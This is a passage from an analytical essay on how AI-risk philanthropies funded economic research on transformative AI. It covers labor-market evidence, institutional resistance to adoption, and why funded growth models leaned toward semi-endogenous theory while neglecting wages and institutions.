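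Larger estimates of job losses depend on stronger assumptions. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organizations that study work, calculated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implied. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Most of the evidence fits a slowdown in hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI, with no sign yet of mass displacement.

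### Who paid for labor economics

Labor economists who study AI have had support from many sources. The November 2025 version of the ADP study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), acknowledges data from ADP and funding from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Donors listed on the lab's *Support* page include the Russell Sage Foundation, the National Science Foundation, Google, Microsoft and ADP.

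The same list includes Open Philanthropy, under both its old and new names, and Good Ventures. It also includes two other funders concerned with AI risk, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. AI risk funders therefore supported a lab that does prominent work on jobs, but the list doesn't match gifts to studies, so it isn't evidence that any of this money paid for the ADP research.

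One of the gifts is public. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* records a $120,000 grant for a workshop on the economic and societal effects of transformative AI, which the lab helped organize. That is about 1% of what Epoch AI had received from the same funder by March 2025. Epoch does much besides economics, so the gap in economics funding is smaller than this suggests, though probably still large.

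The other studies came out through universities, public bodies and companies. The Rockwool Foundation's Berlin institute and the University of Chicago circulated versions of the Danish research, and the Banque de France published the French study. Fairlie and Wu's paper appeared in a series run by a public institute in Luxembourg. These institutions may not have paid for the research, but none of them focuses mainly on AI catastrophe. Revelio, which sells workforce data, published its own analysis.

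Acemoglu's main institutional support came from donors interested in inequality. He leads the Stone Center at MIT with the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson. The Stone Foundation funds it and 11 other centers that study wealth inequality, and the work began with a gift from the Hewlett Foundation. Labor economists therefore didn't depend on AI risk funders and had little reason to present their research as being about catastrophe.

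### Do wages matter to catastrophic risk?

Someone defending the funders' priorities could argue that a philanthropy worried about catastrophe should pay for research that helps prevent one. Falling wages are bad, but societies can recover from them. Wage data are also of little use for predicting when dangerous AI will arrive, and other donors already support research on wages.

The claim that societies can recover is plausible while people still have tasks that machines don't do. In the example economy, wages recovered once owners had bought more machines. After full automation, nothing in the model raises wages again. People could still live well from investments or public payments. If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. But someone would have to give them that 1%, and people whose work nobody needs have less power to demand it. They couldn't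 strike, and governments would depend less on taxing their pay. A permanent loss of income and influence for most of humanity would be a catastrophe by most definitions, even if no AI accident killed anyone.

The claim about timing conflicts with the funder's own definitions. Karnofsky's 2016 description of transformative AI was partly about jobs and wages, so employment data are one way to measure how close the world is to it. These data lag because firms take years to reorganize, and the Danish results suggest that tasks change well before pay does. Tests of AI systems give earlier warning of what the technology can do, but employment data are more useful for checking whether those abilities are affecting the economy, as the 2020 growth threshold requires.

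The strongest part of the defense is that others already fund studies of jobs. Foundations, central banks and technology companies all have reasons to support them, so another payroll study from an AI risk funder would add relatively little. This argument follows from Open Philanthropy's test of neglectedness, and it is a good reason to spend most of the money elsewhere.

It is a weaker reason to leave wages out of models of full automation. The employment studies described here cover jobs that exist now, and none of them examines what people would earn if machines could do everything. Korinek, Suh and Barnett have begun to study this question. It is much closer to the funders' concerns than call centers are, and answering it takes little extra work, because a growth model with labor in its production function already has most of what is needed to calculate a wage.

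## What institutional economics says about adoption and resistance

Institutional economists argue that rules, political power and organized interests largely decide which technologies a country uses and who gains from them. A licensing law, a union or a minister can keep a person in a job even when a machine can do it better. The growth models in the funded work mostly leave this out. They assume that replacing people with machines will be allowed, and calculate what happens afterward.

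### Technology that most countries don't use

Benjamin Jones pointed out in his review of Davidson's report that most of the world's people live in countries that have not managed to put existing technology to use. They consume 5 to 20 times less than people in the leading economies, and in some places 100 times less, a gap that could be closed without any new inventions.

In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) attributes the gap between rich and poor countries mainly to institutions. He defines these as the economic arrangements that shape incentives, such as property rights and contract law, and the political arrangements that determine who has power and what limits it. Countries with a stronger rule of law are much richer, but that alone is weak evidence that institutions cause wealth, because rich countries can afford better courts.

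To separate cause from effect, Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used the death rates of European colonists. Few Europeans settled where disease killed many of them, and colonial governments there built institutions for extracting wealth from the local population. Larger settler populations could resist such treatment. These differences tended to persist, so death rates from centuries ago help predict the rule of law today. Using only the variation in institutions that death rates predict, Acemoglu estimates that institutions may explain as much as 51% of the income differences among former colonies. The method relies on the strong assumption that the old death rates affect today's incomes only through institutions, but settlers also brought skills and trading connections.

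Acemoglu's theory also explains why bad institutions last. People who profit from them can use the money to stay in power, and then choose rules that protect their profits. They may resist a new technology that would make the country richer if it threatens their power.

### What Jones and Davidson said about resistance

Jones expected resistance in rich countries too. If something much better than airplanes came along, airplane owners and pilots would try to block it. Doctors and lawyers would try to stop AI from displacing them. Governments were unlikely to dismiss nearly all government workers in the short run, because powerful unions typically represent them. Displaced workers already cause political trouble at ordinary growth rates.

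Davidson had suggested getting around such rules by having AI do most of the work while a qualified person gave legal approval. Jones answered that output would then depend on the person, which brings back the bottleneck problem. If approval takes a doctor two minutes instead of the usual twenty, the doctor can handle ten times as many patients, which is a large but limited gain.

Jones and Davidson also disagreed about AI's effect on poor countries. Jones saw no argument for how AI would solve weak property rights, corruption or conflict. Davidson replied that AI could supply the skills that poor countries lack. He noted that skilled people who move to a poor country typically earn nearly as much as they would in a rich one.

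The Foundation for American Innovation notes that people who move in the other direction, from a poor country to the United States, immediately close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans. Their skills don't change when they move, so something about the destination must make them more productive. The two observations are compatible, because an engineer can earn a lot where engineers are scarce. But a million AI engineers in a poor country wouldn't be scarce, and they would have to work with the same courts and officials as everyone else there. The evidence on migrants to the United States is therefore the better guide to what AI could do in a poor country.

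Davidson conceded that political resistance could delay explosive growth significantly, but he didn't think resistance could prevent it permanently. He argued that if just one region let AI and robots automate its economy, its output would grow explosively. Other regions would then probably copy it, or that region would come to dominate gross world product.

### Is one region enough?

The argument assumes that some region is willing to adopt AI, that it can get the inputs it needs, that outsiders don't stop it, and that its growth either spreads to other regions or comes to make up most of world output.

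History gives the first premise some support. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, quoted in Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, pointed out that Britain's guilds were too weak to keep out the technologies behind the industrial revolution. With about 200 countries competing today, at least one government would probably be willing. But the region also needs secure property rights, since few investors will build robot factories where a ruler can seize them. Countries with reliable courts often also have well-organized professions. An authoritarian government could overrule the professions, but by Acemoglu's reasoning it would first want to be sure automation didn't threaten its own power.

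In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson later examined the second premise, asking whether the leading country in AI could come to produce almost everything. No country can make advanced chips alone. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. In one illustration, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third.

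Even without a trade war, most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. Forethought therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies lead in AI. This weakens the one-region argument, because the leading region would need permission from the governments it was supposed to bypass. New factories in Germany, for example, would be subject to German law.

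The third premise is the least secure. Canada used a 100% tariff to keep out cheap Chinese electric cars, and in 2022 it banned 5G equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on security grounds. A trade agreement in 2026 replaced the tariff with a 6.1% duty on up to 49,000 cars a year, so purely economic barriers can fall when both sides have something to gain. Security barriers are harder to remove, and an economy that doubled every two or three years would worry military leaders in neighboring countries. Other countries might only slow the region's growth by refusing to buy its goods, but they could stop it early on by refusing to sell it chips. The Forethought essay leaves out military intervention.

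The fourth premise is the strongest. If the region grows by 40% a year and everyone else by 3%, world growth passes 30% once the region produces 73% of the total. A country that starts with a quarter of gross world product, as the United States does, reaches that share in about seven years. A region that starts with 1% takes about 18 years. These figures assume that the prices of the region's goods stay the same as it makes more of them. If prices fell, it would take longer.

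Starting small adds only about 11 years, but it makes the second premise much harder to satisfy. The small region's output has to rise more than 450-fold on the same territory, compared with about tenfold for the large country. Davidson's reply is therefore much more convincing for the United States or China than for a small country with few regulations.

If growth spreads instead, world output can rise even faster, because other regions no longer hold down the average. The industrial revolution spread slowly and unevenly. British factories were using the new machines by the 1780s, yet in Davidson's data world growth didn't pass 3% until shortly after 1900, and most countries still haven't caught up.

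Davidson's reply is a good answer to the claim that resistance in most countries rules out explosive growth forever. But the report was about growth by 2100, and the reply doesn't show how long resistance would delay explosive growth.

### Regulation as a limit on growth

Governments could also act together, leaving no willing region. Erdil and Besiroglu consider three ways they could slow AI: restricting large training runs, banning AI from certain work such as unsupervised use in hospitals, and using copyright law to limit training data. They take the possibility seriously because training an advanced model requires so much hardware that governments can find it. They add that visible failures of AI systems might scare people into action.

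They still think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards for defying the rules would be enormous. They expect regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power, which has been much more restrictive. Restrictions on training would also get harder to enforce. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, it falls by a factor of between 180 and 10,000 in ten years, and governments would need ever more surveillance to keep up.

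Their main historical case is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s until England gave up in the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, which supports Davidson's claim that growth would spread. It is weaker evidence about a country that doesn't want to use a technology, because the people who received the smuggled machines were eager for them.

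Erdil and Besiroglu also find no compelling evidence that governments could have regulated earlier breakthroughs enough to dampen their effect on growth. But they considered only technologies that succeeded, and nobody can measure the growth a blocked technology would have caused.

Their argument is stronger for limits on training AI than for limits on using it. Cheaper training makes it harder to stop people from having a powerful model, but a law that requires a human surgeon or judge stays about as easy to enforce, since inspecting a hospital, for example, gets no harder. Most of the resistance Jones described would take the form of such laws. Governments would still have a growing incentive to repeal them, but cheaper computing doesn't help anyone get around them.

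### Choosing the direction of technology

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in their 2023 book, *Power and Progress*, that people choose what kind of technology to develop as well as whether to accept it. In a lecture on the book, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu said higher productivity raises wages only if technology makes workers more productive and institutions give them a share of the gains. Many economists assume instead that higher productivity will eventually raise wages because firms will compete for workers.

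His Nobel lecture describes the choice with a curve that shows how well off a rich group and a poor group can be. Some innovations make both groups better off. Others move a society along the curve, either by automating work and raising the return on machines that the rich own or by making less skilled workers more useful. Too much automation can even lower total output if firms give machines tasks that people would do better.

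Beliefs, as well as profits, affect the choice. Acemoglu cites his own research suggesting that chief executives who adopt the idea of "shareholder value", often at business school, pay lower wages. He thinks the belief that AGI is feasible and desirable similarly reflects a particular view of whom computers should replace. Edwards (2025) reports in *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* that Johnson has warned against letting too few innovators control the direction of technology.

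The best evidence that firms have a choice about automation comes from differences between countries. Acemoglu and Johnson argue in their book that where workers have more power, firms have made different choices and, as far as anyone can tell, still compete in world markets. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, finds this a compelling reply to businesses, which often say they must automate to stay competitive.

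It is less clear that governments could make the choice well. Economic Innovation Group's *AI* calls steering AI incredibly difficult and risky. Governments already fund research, but the officials who review grant applications don't consider how an invention will affect the demand for labor and would have trouble predicting it. The international comparison also covers machines that could do only some tasks. If AI could do almost any job for a few thousand dollars a year, a firm that kept its workers would give up far more than a German carmaker does today. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument therefore matters most before full automation, including for whether companies aim for it at all.

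### How fast to adopt a risky technology

A philanthropy worried about catastrophe might also ask how quickly society should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that speeds up growth in every industry but may turn out to have disastrous uses. They cite Aschenbrenner's model of growth and existential risk as one of the closest earlier works, so mainstream economists were reading at least some of the literature close to the funders.

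In the model, nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If it does come, some industries can't switch back to the old technology. When the potential damage is large, an industry should adopt only if

gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

In their example, the technology initially has a 20% probability of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance of one in the first year is 1%. In a disaster, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what they produce.

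Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the new technology very slowly. If it improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the equations imply that no industry should adopt it for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. After 30 years, about 29% of industries should be using it in the slower-growth case, but only 14% in the faster one. Faster improvement delays adoption because it can also increase the damage, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits are far in the future. If the potential damage is small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

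Companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too early because they ignore some of the harm it does to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the industries where it is most dangerous until it has proved reasonably safe. On this view, some of the resistance that Jones described as an obstacle to growth could be useful, though a profession that resists AI to protect its income won't necessarily be in one of those industries.

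The model assumes that people learn whether the technology is dangerous at the same rate even if no one uses it. In practice, many problems are discovered only through use, which is a reason to try the technology early in a few industries, as the authors acknowledge. The model also requires the new technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, here 4% a year, so it can't describe 30% growth without an implausibly high discount rate.

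### Putting institutions into a growth model

Davidson notes that growth models become more ambitious, and therefore more debatable, as they explain more. The funded models mostly take the rules as given or fold them into total factor productivity (TFP), which doesn't distinguish a better court from a better machine. In Acemoglu's theory, the distribution of power changes with the economy and affects what happens next. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption is a decision, whereas in most of the funded models it follows from what the machines can do.

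The simplest way to add institutions is an adoption lag, in which the economy uses AI some years after developers build it. Cotra's 2020 dates suit this because they estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. A ten-year lag moves the 50% date from 2050 to 2060. If probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, the lag also lowers the probability by 2100 from 80% to 74%, because the technology would have to arrive by 2090. The same proportional cut would lower Davidson's 10% to about 9%. A 40-year lag, roughly the time to full adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's example with the slower-improving technology, would move the 50% date to 2090 and lower the probability by 2100 to 56%.

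A ten-year lag therefore makes little difference to a forecast for 2100 but a big difference to one for the next two decades. If AI that can do almost any job arrives in 2032, the lag moves explosive growth from the 2030s to the 2040s.

This assumes that the delay happens only once. Suppose an economy grows by 30% a year by reinvesting its output in new machines. If regulators take ten years to approve AI workers and then step aside, 30% growth starts ten years late. But if every new machine has to wait ten years for a permit, the machines that enter service this year depend on what the economy could afford ten years ago. The growth rate g must then satisfy

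g = 0.30 × e^(−10g)

which gives about 10.5% a year. A recurring delay of this length would prevent explosive growth for as long as it lasted. The investment delays that cost little growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation lasted only a few years. Building permits and drug trials are recurring delays, while a strike against the first robots is closer to a single one.

Institutions could also reserve some tasks for people permanently. Suppose the law reserves a fifth of all tasks, AI becomes infinitely productive at the rest, and displaced workers move to the reserved tasks. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output rises 25-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and tenfold if it is 0.3. At 30% growth a year, the first gain would take about 12 years and the second about 9. Even a permanent ban on automating a fifth of the economy could therefore allow a decade of explosive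 growth if AI took over everything else quickly.

Slow adoption doesn't delay every effect of AI equally. Rules about hospitals and courts slow the growth of output, but they don't stop a laboratory from training a more capable model or a criminal from misusing one.

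## Why funded work favored semi-endogenous models

Most funded models leave out much of what labor and institutional economists study, and nearly all of them treat growth as semi-endogenous, meaning that ideas get harder to find. These separate preferences may have different causes. A funder could have good reasons to prefer growth theory to labor economics and still rely too heavily on one school of growth theory.

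### How strong the lean is

The seven main examples in Trammell's list of growth models used by effective altruists, which date from 2019 to 2025, all rely mainly on semi-endogenous theory. They are Aschenbrenner's paper on existential risk, Trammell's survey with Korinek, Davidson's 2021 report, a 2022 report by Davidson on whether Open Philanthropy should fund basic science, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 survey of ways to estimate how research produces ideas, and two 2025 models of AI feedback loops, one from a team that included Davidson and one from Epoch AI. The 2024 survey, *Estimating Idea Production*, concentrates on the equation for ideas that Charles Jones introduced in 1995.

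Four of the seven have a clear link to Open Philanthropy. Davidson wrote two while on its staff, and two others came from Epoch AI, which it gave general support. The other links are looser. Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of grant records, lists general support for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2023–2024, but the institute had published Aschenbrenner's paper years earlier. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge support from the University of Virginia's business school, and did part of the work at Stanford and the Brookings Institution. Korinek also received a $109,564 grant for research on the economics of transformative AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, according to the institute's *University of Virginia* (2025).

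The table adds other well-known works to those on Trammell's list. It is not exhaustive, and a table that started from labor economics would include different works, such as Barnett's essay on wages.

| Work | Link to AI risk funders | Growth model | Wages | Institutions | Acemoglu or Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman (2020) | Open Philanthropy staff | Idea-based; fits a curve to world output | Not modeled | Not modeled | Minor or absent |
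| Cotra (2020) | Open Philanthropy staff | None; forecasts computing power | Not modeled | Not modeled | Minor or absent |
| Davidson (2021) | Open Philanthropy staff | Mainly semi-endogenous; compares several | Not a main topic | Not modeled; raised by a reviewer | Nordhaus's tests |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | Open Philanthropy grant | Semi-endogenous, plus a model without new ideas | Not a main topic | Regulation, as an objection | Acemoglu on institutions, briefly |
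| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Epoch AI staff | Semi-endogenous | Outside its subject | Outside its subject | Minor or absent |
| *GATE* (2025) | Epoch AI staff | Semi-endogenous, for AI chips and software only | Cannot calculate them | Users can add taxes or limits on training | Cites both on things it leaves out |
| Trammell and Korinek (2025 revision) | Separate grant to Korinek | Both schools; semi-endogenous for full automation | Analyzed in depth | Policy, in the conclusion | Both |
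| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Forethought researchers among the authors | Semi-endogenous | Not a main topic | Not a main topic | Minor or absent |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Financial support from METR | Extends Jones's 1995 model | Not a main topic | Notes that politics could slow deployment | Minor or absent |

Seven of the nine works use a semi-endogenous model for at least part of their argument. Only Trammell and Korinek analyze wages in depth, and they have one of the weakest links to the funders. None of the works includes law or political power in its growth model.

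Economists working on similar questions made different choices. Most of the papers Davidson reviewed that projected world output to 2100 assumed that technology would improve at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Trammell and Korinek note that many analyses of AI and growth, including Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's, focus on production instead of research. So funded work leaned toward semi-endogenous theory even compared with other work on long-run growth. Trammell's list can't show that it also leaned away from labor economics, because he set out to list growth models. Evidence for that has to come from the contents of the works and from grants.

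### Grants to other economists

Open Philanthropy did pay for research on wages, but through its program on macroeconomic policy, which was separate from the one on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Economic Policy Institute* reproduces the record of a 2018 grant of $700,000 over two years to an American think tank, for work on unemployment, wage growth, inflation and productivity. The grant was almost six times what Open Philanthropy gave Stanford for its workshop on the economics of transformative AI.

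Open Philanthropy gave an early grant for work on AI to the economist Robin Hanson, whose growth model Davidson later used. It explained that Hanson knew economics and AI, was an original thinker, and was particularly interested in scenarios where AI transforms the world. It didn't expect him to do the work soon without the grant, and was fairly confident that no other funder planned to support it. The same reasoning would have counted against most labor economists, who could find money elsewhere and weren't studying such scenarios.

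The largest exception came in 2026, when Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the planned spending at $10–30 million. Mousa, the program officer who announced it, describes one future in which explosive growth makes it technically possible to end poverty, but with no guarantee that the poor share in the gains, and another in which AI takes over the remote work that poorer countries sell abroad and their governments lose the wage taxes that pay for health and welfare. One example project in University at Albany's *Co-Efficient Giving* would help emerging economies withstand labor market disruption.

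The call covers much of what the growth models leave out, but it also covers drug trials and medical regulation, so economists may receive only part of the money. Like the 2018 grant, it comes from outside the AI risk program. The organization was evidently willing to fund research on pay and distribution, but treated these as questions about poverty or economic policy more than AI risk.

These examples don't show what share of the money went to each kind of economics. Longterm Wiki lists more than 2,600 other grants from the same funder, and general support for a group like Epoch AI can pay for many kinds of research.

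### A question that growth theory could answer

Karnofsky prompted Davidson's investigation into whether economics ruled out growth of 30% a year by 2100. A labor economist's task model would have been unsuited to that question because it takes the pace of automation as given.

This explains well why Davidson turned to growth theory. It doesn't explain the choice of semi-endogenous models, because Erdil and Besiroglu could get growth above 30% without any new ideas. It also doesn't explain why institutions played such a small part. A long enough political delay would push explosive growth past 2100, which makes institutions relevant to Davidson's question.

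The explanation fits later works less well. *GATE* simulates the economy year by year through the transition to full automation, when wages and politics would matter a lot. *GATE* says it leaves most of this out because retraining, job searches and new tasks would have made the simulation harder to compute, and because of "relatively limited interest in labor markets". To avoid choosing how AI companies compete, the model also has a single imaginary planner make every investment decision for the good of society. Without markets, the model has no market prices, so it can't calculate wages or interest rates.

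Epoch AI knew that this was a loss. Its plans for future work include a version with markets, partly because prices would let researchers check the model against data early. It also suggested adding rules that keep people in certain occupations, such as law. Convenience therefore explains some of the gaps in *GATE*, but Epoch also said that labor markets weren't a priority.

### Belief in the theory

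The simplest explanation for choosing semi-endogenous models over other growth models is that the authors thought they were right. Davidson assigned them a probability of about 75% as an explanation of recent growth, partly because many rival models have the knife-edge problem. Erdil and Besiroglu argued that the theory explains both the long acceleration of growth and its end. It also explains why the highest sustained growth rates have been of the same order as the highest population growth rates, around 3% a year. They also cited two studies in which semi-endogenous models fit recent data better than their rivals.

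These grounds are reasonable but leave room for doubt. The data on early growth are poor, and "of the same order" is a loose test. Trammell also favors the theory, but he thinks rising difficulty explains most, not all, of the decline in progress per researcher. The standard evidence for the theory is that each product takes ever more research to improve. He points out that the rival school can also explain this if companies replace products that have become hard to improve with new ones.

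The theory also predicts that growth will slow without advanced AI, which someone looking only for fast growth would not have chosen. Alongside the chance of explosive growth, Davidson reported a probability of at least 25% that by 2100 the world economy would be taking about 50 years to double, which is growth of about 1.4% a year. A slowdown would make AI matter more by comparison, so the prediction isn't entirely inconvenient for a funder of AI work, but it does suggest that Davidson accepted the theory's implications even when they didn't favor fast growth.

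Better evidence comes from the 2022 report on science funding, in which Davidson used the same theory for a decision that wasn't about AI risk. He would have had less reason to do so if he had adopted the theory only because it made AI look important. The science report came a year after the one on AI, so this example doesn't fit another explanation the report has prompted, that the funder already used these models to judge science and then applied them to AI. Habit could still have influenced later work.

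Shared belief in a theory can make a body of research more one-sided than anyone intended. If every researcher gives a theory a 75% chance of being right and builds a model on the best theory available, all the models will use the same one. Dividing the effort in proportion to the odds would have based about two of the nine works in the table on a different theory. None of the authors acted unreasonably, but a funder looking at all nine works could have paid for a serious attempt at the alternative.

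Trammell eventually made that attempt himself. He found that almost all the second-wave models, in which a growing population spreads its research over more products, imply that an economy could achieve infinite output almost immediately by quickly ceasing to make most of its products. This makes the authors' preference look better in hindsight. But nobody had noticed how widespread the problem was, which is a sign of how little attention the second-wave models had received.

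### A small circle of people

Trammell thinks the effective altruism community may have "anchored too much" on the semi-endogenous view because of flukes. One was that Charles Jones, the theory's main proponent, had long been interested in AI, existential risk and the distant future. Another was that several researchers in the community, including Davidson and Trammell himself, happened to find the theory convincing.

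The acknowledgments support the idea of a small circle. Korinek wrote or commented on five of the nine works in the table, and Trammell and Davidson each contributed to at least three. Basil Halperin co-wrote both 2026 papers. He and Trammell had worked together as research assistants on *ETAI White Paper* (2024), a proposal for how economists should study transformative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab funded that proposal. Charles Jones, whose equation most of these works use, commented on Davidson's report.

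Close ties can also result from agreement, since people who share an interest read each other's drafts. Jones is prominent enough in growth economics that researchers with no connection to him would probably have used his model. He also helped develop an unwelcome argument, the bottleneck objection.

The group of researchers has also grown. Cunningham and eight coauthors work at METR and several universities, including Columbia, Yale and MIT. They still start from Jones's 1995 model. This could be because newcomers find the theory convincing or because they learn it from the same few papers.

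Ties are a poor explanation for the neglect of wages. Korinek has the most ties of anyone in the table, and he has written about what full automation would do to wages, so the funders' research community had someone who could raise the question. Most of the models he advised on still didn't address it.

### Few economists studying full automation

Open Philanthropy could fund only people who wanted to do the work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* observes that most economists who study AI don't consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Trammell and Korinek write that economists have only recently begun to explore transformative AI in earnest. Davidson, writing in 2021, had far more growth models he could adapt to full automation than studies of how wages or laws would respond to it.

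Labor economists also had other sources of funding. The Sloan Foundation's *Carnegie Mellon University* (2025) records about $1.6 million for a study of AI and labor markets. Schmidt Sciences funds research on AI and work, and its review panel included Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson. Equitable Growth chose 12 scholars for projects on subjects such as AI and workers' power. AI companies fund research too. Anthropic's *Economic Futures program*, for example, offers $10,000 to $50,000 for studies of up to six months.

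The dated grants are from 2025, though, so they can't explain choices that Open Philanthropy made in 2020 and 2021. Short studies of current jobs also don't show what happens when machines can do everything. Funders other than AI risk philanthropies may soon support work on that question too. The Sloan Foundation paid for a workshop on transformative AI in September 2025, according to NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025).

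A shortage of interested economists explains the lack of labor studies better than it explains the gaps in the growth models, because the people who built those models could have added wages themselves.

### Conclusions that suited the funder

The least charitable explanation is that funders liked research that justified their priorities. Open Philanthropy had an interest in the result, because a high chance of explosive growth strengthened the case for a program it was already running. Davidson worked for Open Philanthropy, which would use his answer and whose head had suggested the question.

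An interested funder can influence a field by choosing people who already take an idea seriously, without changing anyone's conclusions. Open Philanthropy listed Hanson's interest in transformative scenarios as a reason for supporting him, which makes sense for a grant to study those scenarios. But economists who consider them far-fetched are unlikely to spend years on them. A field funded this way will have a larger share of believers than the profession does, even if everyone in it is honest.

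There is little sign of anything worse in the published record. Davidson's main estimate put the chance of explosive growth at 10% or more, and Open Philanthropy published a review that put it at about zero. METR supported the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who concluded that AI was not yet speeding up its own progress enough for that progress to keep accelerating. In *GATE*, Epoch AI left out AI's effect on research other than work on AI chips and software, partly because including it could produce growth too fast for the model to handle. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make the estimates too low, and a team that wanted the most dramatic answer could have included the effect. However, *GATE* also assumes a planner who invests far more in AI than real companies do, which raises the estimates.

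Semi-endogenous theory was also less dramatic than some rival models, which more readily predict a lasting explosion in growth from automating research alone. Using the standard estimate of how hard ideas are to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that under semi-endogenous theory, automating research alone would raise long-run technology growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from about 0.33% to 0.5%, though a temporary burst could be much faster.

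The funder's interest therefore explains the decision to study explosive growth better than it explains the choice of theory. It may also have affected how closely anyone examined the weak points. Davidson had spent very little time on bottlenecks, the subject his critics considered most important. An organization with more to lose from an overestimate might have asked for more work on them before relying on the report.

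### Epoch's case for broad automation

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, one of the main recipients of the funder's money, dispute a central part of the usual story, that AI will change the economy mainly by speeding up research and development. They call this view surprisingly influential for one without rigorous economic support.

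Its main evidence is a breakdown of past American growth. Output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. TFP growth accounted for 0.8 percentage points of this, and the essay attributes about half of that to research, with private and public research each contributing around 0.2 points. Research therefore explains only about 20% of the growth in labor productivity. About half came from workers having more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

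That 20% probably understates how much growth ultimately came from research. Better technology makes new equipment worth buying, so some of the growth attributed to equipment wouldn't have happened without research. In the production function from the bakery example, each 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.4%. By that reckoning, research was responsible for about 30% of the growth. This is still a minority, which supports Epoch's basic point.

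The essay also argues that if AI automated everything, most of the gain would come from ordinary work rather than research. A 1% increase in labor raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

But these figures suggest that the first AI workers could add more to output by doing research than by doing ordinary work. Increasing research labor by 1% costs a twentieth as much as increasing all labor by 1%, and has about a fifth of the effect on output. A dollar's worth of extra research labor would therefore add about four times as much output as a dollar's worth of ordinary labor, though it would take longer. Epoch replies that most of the benefit of research goes to other companies, so the owner of an AI system would often earn more by using it for ordinary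 work. That is a good reason to expect broad deployment, but a government or an AI company with its own research might choose to use AI for research instead.

Past growth also reflects a world in which researchers were scarce. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Using even part of it for research would make the world's research effort grow much faster than it did at any point in the data from 1988 to 2022.

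Epoch expects AI to automate ordinary jobs before research, because research involves much more than reasoning. In the essay, Epoch goes through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI could do all this, it could also do most other jobs.

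So far, the order has been partly reversed, with AI becoming very useful in mathematics, software and AI research before having much effect on ordinary businesses. Most of the work in those three fields can be done on a computer, though, so they don't contradict Epoch's claim about medical science. The claim that society will go through waves of visible job losses before AI transforms science looks weaker, because AI could transform some sciences well before it can run a laboratory.

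If Epoch is right about the order, the funders had more reason to pay attention to labor economics than their models imply. Employment would change before research sped up, so the funders could use jobs data as an early sign of a much larger acceleration.

The essay still predicts that growth could become ten times faster or more. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise told an interviewer that they didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible, but expected the economy to double every year or two. According to the description of the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they also considered the whole "alignment" framing wrong and had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. These disagreements are hard to reconcile with a funder that paid only for views it liked. However, people who disagreed about research, safety and timing still agreed about explosive growth, which mattered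 most to the funder's priorities.

Other funded researchers have questioned narrower assumptions. Epoch AI published an argument that standard models let research speed up without limit as the number of researchers grows. Erdil and Besiroglu suggested giving some weight to theories in which institutions are the deeper cause of growth, and being less confident that a larger workforce would be enough. They said the basic picture still seemed persuasive. They treated institutional economics as a reason for doubt and didn't use it to build a different forecast.

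### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Records of rejected applications would be especially useful. If Open Philanthropy's AI program repeatedly rejected applications from labor and institutional economists, its preferences helped cause the lean toward semi-endogenous models. If hardly any applied, a shortage of interested economists is a better explanation, although the program may have given them little reason to apply.

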